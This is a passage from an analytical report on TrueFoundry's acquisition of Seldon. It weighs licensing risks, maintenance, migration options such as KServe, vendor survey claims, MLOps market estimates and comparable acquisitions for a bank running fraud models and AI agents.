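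The commercial licence may give long-standing customers less security than they expect. Seldon's standard agreement lasts a year and renews automatically unless either side gives 30 days' notice. Seldon can also end it at any time, without a reason, by notifying the customer, and the agreement promises no refund in that case. It limits Seldon's total liability to £500. It also restricts production use to "a non-commercial context". Since the licence is for businesses, this presumably only forbids reselling the software.

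Large banks usually negotiate their own contracts, which override the standard agreement. The bank's lawyers should check whether its contract has the same clauses on termination and uninstalling. They also need to know whether TrueFoundry bought Seldon's shares or its business, because that determines which company can now renew the contract. On 2 December 2026, more than five months after the announcement, the licence page still named Seldon Technologies Limited as the licensor.

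Waiting for the BSL to expire won't help much. In January 2028 the bank could run Core 1.18.0 for free, but that code would be four years old. The security fixes in 1.19.0 won't be free for production use until 2030.

### The code since the sale

Seldon's *Releases* listed Core 1.19.0, from January 2026, and Core 2.10.2, from December 2025, as the newest versions on 11 June 2026, thirteen days before the announcement. Core had therefore gone about five months without a release when TrueFoundry announced the deal. That list can't show whether TrueFoundry has released anything for Core since.

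MLServer 1.7.1, which Seldon released on 6 June 2025, was still the newest version on 18 November 2026, according to Seldon's package page *mlserver 1.7.1*. It doesn't support Python 3.13, which came out in October 2024. Alibi Detect 0.13.0, from December 2025, was still the newest version on 24 August. Developers sometimes fix code between releases, but a bank that wanted those fixes would have to build and test the software itself.

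On 13 July, Seldon's *MLServer* page on GitHub, where Seldon publishes its code, had no notice of the sale, an end to support or archiving, which would close the project to changes. This is only mildly encouraging, because a new owner would leave the page as it was whether it planned to continue the project or hadn't decided. TrueFoundry's two posts and press release don't give an end-of-support date for any Seldon product.

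Somebody has to continue the kind of maintenance done in Seldon's last releases. Core 1.19.0 has no major new features, but it fixes known vulnerabilities, moves the software to Python 3.12 and extends testing to Kubernetes 1.35. Seldon's *release 1.19.0* also lists examples that the company disabled or removed, including those for GPUs. The release came about 19 months after version 1.18.2. Eight people contributed to it, and two of them made about two-thirds of its roughly 95 changes. If those two didn't join TrueFoundry, the company may lack much of the recent knowledge of Core 1.

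Core 2.10.2 fixed faults that could have caused serious trouble at the bank. If Kafka was down when Core 2 tried to create a pipeline, the pipeline stayed broken even after Kafka recovered. Core 2 now retries every minute, up to ten times by default, so engineers may still have to repair a pipeline by hand after a Kafka outage of more than about ten minutes. Another fault could stop administrators from changing anything for hours. A third kept MLServer from applying the number of parallel workers a customer had set, because the installer passed that number under the wrong name. A bank that stays on Core 2 should install 2.10.2 if it hasn't already.

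### Moving, staying or switching to KServe

KServe, formerly KFServing, is an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, and companies can use it in production for free. It accepts V2 requests and can run MLServer, so the bank's model files, server settings and request format would carry over about as well as they would to AI Deploy. Its canary rollouts also divide traffic by percentage. It can chain models, but it calls them directly and has no equivalent of Core 2's Kafka joins, so the bank would have to redesign any pipeline that uses those joins.

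MLServer has some support outside Seldon, which makes KServe a safer choice. *Tech Preview for Seldon MLServer Runtime in OpenShift AI*, an entry in Red Hat's public work tracker, shows that Red Hat engineers were preparing MLServer for the company's commercial AI platform in December 2025. A technology preview comes without full production support, and according to the entry, testers had just found a problem. But Red Hat had a reason to keep MLServer working before the sale, and it probably still does.

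KServe users also have maintenance to do. Kubeflow, a collection of open-source machine-learning tools that includes KServe, published a security scan of its container images from 15 December 2025. KServe's 16 images contained 35 critical vulnerabilities and 535 high-severity ones. They made up 18% of the images but had 34% of the critical vulnerabilities. Such scans count every known flaw in every installed package, including packages an attacker could never reach. There is no matching count for Seldon's images. Still, a bank that runs KServe without a paid supplier should expect to check and rebuild its images regularly.

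| | Move to AI Deploy | Stay on Seldon | Switch to KServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to use it in production | A contract with TrueFoundry | A commercial licence, or a version from before the BSL | Free |
| Kafka pipelines | TrueFoundry says they will map across | No change | Redesign |
| Security fixes | TrueFoundry, for its own software | TrueFoundry, or the bank itself for the old free versions | The KServe project, the bank or a paid supplier |
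| Main risk | Conversion is harder than promised | Support ends at short notice | The bank's engineers take on too much |

Maintaining Seldon's software without a supplier is the least attractive choice for most users. The bank would have to start from a version released before Seldon adopted the BSL and write its own fixes, because any code it copied from later versions would still be under the BSL. Many of the changes in Core 1.19.0 only update third-party software, such as Python and Go, and the bank could make those itself. Faults in the scheduler would be much harder to fix. If the work took two engineers at £150,000 each, including overheads, it would cost £300,000 a year. Seldon's six best-known customers would have paid an average of £310,000 each if it had no others, so the bank might save nothing.

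If the bank pays for a licence and maintains the current version itself, it faces other drawbacks. Under the standard agreement, any changes the bank makes belong to Seldon, and the bank must hand them over. It also can't let outsiders work on the software, so it couldn't bring in a consulting firm or hire former Seldon employees as contractors.

Leaving Core 2 is a fairly small project for a bank that only serves single models through V2. KServe is probably the better replacement if the bank has good Kubernetes engineers, because the bank would no longer depend on one small company's plans. A bank with fewer engineers might reasonably pay TrueFoundry to do the work. Neither choice affects the bank's plans for agents, since it can buy TrueFoundry's gateway without AI Deploy.

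A bank with dozens of Kafka pipelines should stay on Core 2 for now and ask TrueFoundry to convert one pipeline, preferably one with a join, before agreeing to move the rest. At its next renewal, the bank should also get TrueFoundry to agree to supply security fixes until a set date and to let the bank keep running its installed version after that. The right to keep running it matters more, because without it the bank might have to remove a working fraud system before the replacement is ready.

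## The business case for combining predictive models and agents

The bank can buy TrueFoundry's gateway and leave its fraud model where it is, so TrueFoundry has to give it a reason to buy both from one company. TrueFoundry's technical post argues that separate stacks "with two vendors and two governance models" soon become expensive and fragile. It adds that new AI spending flows through the gateway. SiliconANGLE calls TrueFoundry an alternative to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Put together, the argument has four premises:

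1. Large companies run predictive models and agents side by side, and separate systems cost them more.
2. Their new AI spending goes to LLMs and agents, and passes through gateways.
3. Seldon's customers will buy a gateway from Seldon's new owner.
4. One independent supplier serves them better than a cloud provider's platform or a set of specialised tools.

There is good evidence that companies use both kinds of AI, and very little that Seldon's customers will buy the gateway.

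### Whether two systems cost more than one

Examroom.ai, a TrueFoundry customer that provides exams for universities and certification bodies, runs both. According to a TrueFoundry case study, it has more than 60 AI systems, including image recognition for marking answer sheets, forecasting models and LLMs that support candidates. In another case study, TrueFoundry describes Innovaccer, a healthcare software company that uses AI to sort patients by risk and to summarise clinical information.

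Examroom.ai also reports that releasing a service now takes less than two hours instead of five or six days, and that three engineers who had worked full-time on operations have moved to other work. But these savings came from TrueFoundry's deployment platform, which replaced clusters that engineers had managed largely by hand. Examroom.ai adopted the gateway later. A bank whose Core 2 installation already works well shouldn't expect the same result. TrueFoundry's technical post also gives no figures for what a second system costs.

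The saving could be modest, on a rough calculation. Suppose each engineer costs £150,000 a year including overheads, and a shared platform lets the bank employ one fewer. If moving the fraud models takes four engineers six months, the move would cost £300,000 in staff time and pay for itself in two years, provided software fees stayed the same. That return is acceptable for many projects but low for a risky change to a payment system.

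There is a better case for keeping fraud scores and refunds in a single record, but the bank needs only the gateway for this and doesn't have to move the fraud model. The disputes agent gets the score by calling a tool, and the gateway can record that call wherever the model runs.

### TrueFoundry's survey on auditing

TrueFoundry's *5 Production Truths Enterprise AI Leaders Learned the Hard Way* (2026) is the company's main evidence that businesses have lost track of their AI. It draws on more than 200 responses from March and April 2026, all from companies with agents in production. About a third of respondents worked in financial services, and 44% worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion, so the sample looks a lot like Seldon's customers. TrueFoundry found that 76% lacked fully unified logging across their models and agents, and 56% had no central control layer.

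TrueFoundry exaggerated when it used the 76% to claim in its press release headline that most enterprises "cannot audit" their AI systems. The figure combines the 61% who logged some of their models with the 15% who had little or no structured logging. A bank that recorded every call by its disputes agent but not those by a marketing chatbot would count towards the 76%, even though it could audit its refunds.

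TrueFoundry sells a remedy for the problems its survey describes, and the survey report ends by recommending the company's gateway. The report says respondents "were not customers", yet one of its named contributors is a vice-president at examroom.ai, the subject of a TrueFoundry customer case study. The case study is undated, so examroom.ai may have become a customer after the survey, but the claim needs explaining. The report also says in one place that 95% of respondents run agents in production and in another that all of them do. Its breakdown of job titles adds up to 100% without a category for engineers, though several of the named contributors are engineers. The public version doesn't explain how TrueFoundry found its respondents.

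The basic finding is still believable, because companies often buy new software faster than they learn to monitor it. But the published results help the case for a gateway, not the case for buying Seldon, because they are about LLMs and agents and don't compare companies that also run predictive models on the same platform with companies that don't.

### How many companies use agents

SiliconANGLE reported that 78% of enterprises have agent pilots but only 14% have reached production scale. Both figures come from *AI Agent Scaling Gap March 2026* (2026) by Digital Applied, an agency that sells help with moving agents from pilots into production. Digital Applied says it surveyed 650 technology leaders. It defines production scale as an agent handling more than half of its intended work across the organisation, with automated monitoring and a plan for incidents.

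But Digital Applied names no polling firm and publishes no questionnaire or data. Some of its results are also suspiciously neat. The 14% would be 91 organisations, and it says that every one of them had built automated tests before its agent processed any live tasks. Surveys of 91 large organisations rarely produce a unanimous answer, and this one matches what Digital Applied sells, so both figures are best ignored.

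Surveys with a clearer origin produce figures from 11% to 96%, mostly because they count different things. The 96% comes from OutSystems, a software company that commissioned a survey of 1,879 IT leaders. That survey counted any use of agents, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*. The 11% comes from the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed 2,110 senior leaders and counted only companies actively scaling agents across their operations, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

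KPMG's own figures show how much the definition matters. In 2025 it found that about a third of organisations had fully deployed agents, three times the share in each of the two previous quarters, according to CIO Dive. Agents were spreading, so a fall to 11% by the following March is hard to believe, and the two surveys probably asked different companies different questions. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Adoption 2026* (2026) cites an S&P Global figure between the two, with 31% of enterprises having at least one agent in production.

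Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* has the largest of these samples, with more than 3,200 leaders. Only a quarter had moved 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. This figure covers AI of every kind, so it is a poor measure of agents, but it suggests that many companies had more trials than working systems.

Usage records would be better evidence than surveys. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, counted activity at more than 20,000 organisations and found that the use of multi-agent workflows grew by 327% in four months, according to DIGIT. That growth may have started from a very low level, and Databricks measured it on its own platform, where it wants to sell more of these workflows. Still, the upward trend is clear enough. By early 2026 most large companies were using agents somewhere, but a much smaller share depended on them, though that share has probably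 grown since.

### Where the money goes

TrueFoundry says in a technical post that predictive machine learning is "mostly built" and that new investment goes to LLMs and agents. Broad spending figures fit this. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) estimates AI infrastructure revenue at $337 billion in 2025 and forecasts that inference will keep it growing. But that total includes chips, storage and networking, and doesn't show how much spending involves a gateway.

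A gateway's owner also doesn't automatically receive the money spent on calls that pass through it. If the bank spends £50,000 a month on LLM calls, most of that goes to the LLM's provider, and TrueFoundry gets its agreed gateway fee. The bank could also use a free gateway, and then gateway suppliers would earn nothing from the calls.

In a release, TrueFoundry (2026) quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 70% of software teams building multimodal applications, which handle images or sound as well as text, will use AI gateways by 2028. The forecast covers only these teams and presumably includes free gateways.

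TrueFoundry's other evidence is its traffic, which it puts at more than a trillion tokens a day. Three of its published customer summaries give token totals of 29.2 billion, 15.4 billion and more than 40 billion. Together they equal about two hours of traffic at the claimed rate. Some of these totals may be old, but most of the trillion must come from customers whose usage TrueFoundry hasn't published, and a few very large ones could account for nearly all of it. If so, the daily figure is weak evidence that a typical Seldon customer needs a gateway.

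### The size of the MLOps market

Citing Precedence Research and Mordor Intelligence, SiliconANGLE also values the MLOps market at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion in 2026 and projects $32 billion to $56 billion by the early 2030s. Mordor Intelligence's *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)* gives $5.83 billion for 2026 and $32.01 billion for 2031. The $3 billion and $56 billion figures presumably come from Precedence.

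Other publishers disagree widely:

| Publisher | Estimate for 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| SNS Insider | About $2.6bn, from $1.84bn in 2025 and growth of 41.6% | $84.47bn in 2035 |
| Global Market Insights | $5.33bn | $48.44bn in 2035 |
| Mordor Intelligence | $5.83bn | $32.01bn in 2031 |
| Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence | $8.4bn | $17.8bn in 2031 |

The highest estimate for 2026, from Knowledge Sourcing Intelligence's *Machine Learning Model Operationalization Management (MLOPS) Market*, is more than three times the lowest. The public summaries don't show how the publishers reached their totals, and there are signs of carelessness. SNS Insider's 2025 figure would grow to about $60 billion by 2035 at 41.6% a year, but SNS Insider forecasts $84 billion. The 2024 value and growth rate in Global Market Insights' *MLOps Market Size* (2024) imply about $2.3 billion for 2025, but less than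 two years later the company's *MLOps Market Size & Share 2026-2035* (2026) put 2025 at $3.90 billion.

None of these figures belongs in a case for the deal. They also fit poorly with TrueFoundry's view that predictive AI is mostly built, since a market can't be mostly finished and about to grow several times over. The mismatch probably arises because publishers now count tools for LLMs and agents as MLOps. Mordor Intelligence, for example, lists the merging of these tools among its reasons for growth. It also profiles Seldon as one of 21 companies in the market, though Seldon's turnover was less than 0.1% of Mordor's total for the market in 2025.

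### Whether Seldon's customers will buy the gateway

Buyers of AI software are short of time, which should help suppliers they already know. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), a third of respondents said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Of all the tools they named, 69% came up only once. A Seldon customer choosing among hundreds of similar products might well talk to TrueFoundry, Seldon's new owner, before an unfamiliar supplier.

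But a customer who takes the call may not buy. In TrueFoundry's survey, only 14% of respondents named a central control layer as their main investment for 2026, compared with 27% who chose more tools for their agents and 25% who chose more agents. This result goes against TrueFoundry's interest, so it is more believable than most of the survey's other results. If Seldon's customers have similar priorities, about one in seven would put a gateway first. Some of the rest would still buy one, and some already have one.

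TrueFoundry's customer page doesn't name any of the six large Seldon customers that Bajaj and SiliconANGLE mention, although several of its entries are anonymous. There is no public sign yet that the cross-selling has worked.

At a low price, the deal is a reasonable bet for TrueFoundry even if most of Seldon's customers don't buy TrueFoundry's gateway. If TrueFoundry paid £3 million, ten customers each spending £100,000 a year on the gateway would bring in that much in three years, before the cost of serving them. At £1 million, three or four would be enough. TrueFoundry may also earn something from Seldon's existing contracts, particularly if it can support them with fewer people than Seldon employed.

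A partnership would have been the cautious way to test demand. Analysys Mason's *AI and data software providers are turning to acquisitions* (2025) describes partnerships as a lower-risk way to fill gaps in a product range, with little money up front. In the same paper, almost 70% of the deals tracked in the first half of 2025, among software companies that serve telecoms operators, had some link to agents. Most of those buyers wanted agent expertise, but TrueFoundry wanted customers. Given Seldon's finances, it might not have survived long enough as a partner to introduce TrueFoundry to any, or a rival gateway company could have bought it.

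### What happened after three similar deals

Neptune, whose software tracked experiments while companies trained their models, is the harshest recent example for users. OpenAI agreed to buy it in December 2025. The companies didn't disclose the price, but the news site The Information reported just under $400 million in OpenAI stock, according to TechInformed. Neptune's customers included Samsung, Roche and HP.

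Neptune (2025) announced the closure on 3 December and gave customers of its hosted service about three months to export their data. The service shut down on 6 March 2026, after which customers could no longer log in or recover anything, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*. Trainy, which built a replacement, said its customers panicked about losing years of records and having to rewrite code. Trainy had a product to sell them, but three months is clearly short notice for a large company.

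Customers who ran Neptune on their own machines had a different problem. Neptune planned to delete the online stores for its installer and container images on 8 March. Installed copies might keep running, but a customer that had to rebuild its cluster afterwards would have had nothing to install. Seldon's customers also run the software themselves, so the bank should keep its own copies of every Seldon image and installer it uses, which costs almost nothing.

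BentoML is the closest match to Seldon, because it also makes software for serving models. Modular, another AI infrastructure company, acquired it in early 2026, and no reliable price seems to be available. BentoML called the sale a "strategic product acquisition". Modular promised that customer commitments would continue without disruption and that the open-source project would keep its Apache 2.0 licence. In a later forum post, Modular repeated that BentoML was still fully open source. The post also listed the future of BentoCloud, BentoML's hosted service, among the topics for a public question session.

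The licence protects BentoML's users better than the promise does. If Modular loses interest, they can keep using the newest version and pay someone else to maintain it. Seldon's users can do that with MLServer but not with the current version of Core.

The third company, Portkey, made an AI gateway. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May 2026, less than four weeks before the Seldon announcement. Portkey's gateway became the core gateway of Prisma AIRS, a platform for securing AI (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). Palo Alto Networks didn't say in the release whether customers can still buy the gateway by itself.

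The price Palo Alto Networks paid for Portkey is uncertain. The New Stack's *Palo Alto Networks makes a $700M-class AI bet on Portkey gateway* (2026) gives a figure in its headline but no source for it, and CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To Acquire AI Gateway Startup Portkey* says the terms were not disclosed. In September, on its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Palo Alto Networks said Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The company had owned Portkey for only two months of that financial year, so this is better evidence of demand for AI security than of demand for gateways.

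In each case, the buyer's motive is a fair guide to what happened to the product. OpenAI wanted Neptune's tools for its own research and had no use for Neptune's customers. Modular wanted a product that developers already liked, so it had good reason to keep that product open. Palo Alto Networks wanted a part for a larger platform. TrueFoundry wants Seldon's customers, so it has a strong reason not to shut them out as OpenAI did with Neptune's. It has much less reason to keep developing Core 2, since it has its own product for that job.

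### The alternatives to TrueFoundry

Other companies besides TrueFoundry offer one place for predictive models and agents. According to Mordor Intelligence, Databricks extended MLflow, a set of tools for managing models, to cover both traditional machine learning and generative AI in June 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) added a newer version of MLflow to its SageMaker AI platform in May 2026, with tracing for multi-step LLM workflows, and released an MCP server with access controls and logging the same month. Mordor's market totals are of little use, but readers can check its claims about these product releases.

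The gateway business is crowded too. Besides Portkey, The New Stack names LiteLLM, Kong AI Gateway and Cloudflare AI Gateway. It describes LiteLLM as the open-source starting point for teams that have not reached production scale. Kong is adding controls for traffic between agents, and Cloudflare has added unified billing. The bank broadly has three options:

| Option | Examples | Main attraction | Main drawback |
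|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud or data platform | AWS, Microsoft, Google, Databricks | Fits the contracts, logins and data the bank already has there | Awkward if some models run elsewhere, and hard to leave |
| An independent platform | TrueFoundry, DataRobot | Can run across several clouds or in the bank's own data centre | A smaller supplier, which another company could buy |
| Specialised tools | KServe with LiteLLM, Kong or Cloudflare | The bank can replace one tool and keep the rest | The bank's engineers have to connect and maintain them |

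A bank that keeps nearly everything on AWS has little reason to add TrueFoundry, unless AWS's gateway features turn out to be poor. An independent platform makes most sense for a bank that runs its fraud models in its own data centre and its agents in the cloud, or that uses two clouds and wants the same rules in both. Many of Seldon's customers may be in that position, because software that runs on any Kubernetes cluster appeals most to companies that don't want to rely on a cloud provider's own tools. So an independent supplier is probably better for a fair number of Seldon's customers, though not for large companies in general.

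### Reasons to keep the two systems apart

The people who build agents are often not the people who build predictive models. Intel Capital, which led TrueFoundry's largest known funding round, said when explaining its investment that machine-learning scientists mainly created traditional models, while developers and AI engineers were increasingly building generative AI applications, with shorter development cycles. At the bank, the fraud team that chose Seldon might have no say in which gateway the developers of the disputes agent use. If both groups had to use one platform, each could end up with tools better suited to the other's work.

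The teams that build predictive models and the teams that build agents usually don't run the clusters. An operations team does, and it would rather maintain one system than two. Risk managers and auditors, who have to check both kinds of AI, would also benefit from a shared platform, even if the builders never noticed it. This argument works for a bank with a central operations team, but not where each business unit runs its own systems, because then nobody has the authority to combine them.

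The bank has another reason to keep the fraud model and the disputes agent on separate platforms. The fraud model has to respond much faster, and a fault in it can stop customers from paying for things. Agent software also changes quickly, so a shared platform may need frequent upgrades that don't benefit the fraud model and could disrupt card payments.

TrueFoundry could answer that the fraud model and the agent can share a control plane without sharing a data plane. Card payments needn't pass through the gateway, and the bank can run the two on separate clusters. That removes most of the danger from a surge in agent traffic, but a wrong setting or a bad upgrade in the shared control plane could still affect both clusters. The bank could lower that risk with separate permissions and a separate upgrade schedule for payments. However, each of these precautions reduces the savings that were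 supposed to justify using one platform.

The most serious objection to buying a combined platform is dependence on one supplier, especially after what happened to Neptune's customers. DataRobot, which sells a rival platform, surveyed 413 AI practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries for *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026*, which lists supplier lock-in among the barriers they face. Combined platforms can add to this problem, because a customer that buys more from one supplier finds it harder to switch.

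TrueFoundry's best reply is that its gateway reduces dependence on LLM providers, which can also withdraw at short notice. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date eleven weeks later, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). If the bank's LLM provider did the same, the gateway would make it easier to switch the disputes agent to another provider.

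The bank would then depend on TrueFoundry. Suppose any small supplier has a 10% chance of closing its product within three years. With one supplier for both systems, the bank has a 10% chance of having to replace both at once. With two unrelated suppliers, it has a 19% chance of having to replace at least one system but only a 1% chance of having to replace both. The average number of replacements is the same either way, but replacing both systems at once is a much worse emergency. A bank that has to keep card payments running should usually accept a higher chance of a small emergency to reduce the chance of a large one.
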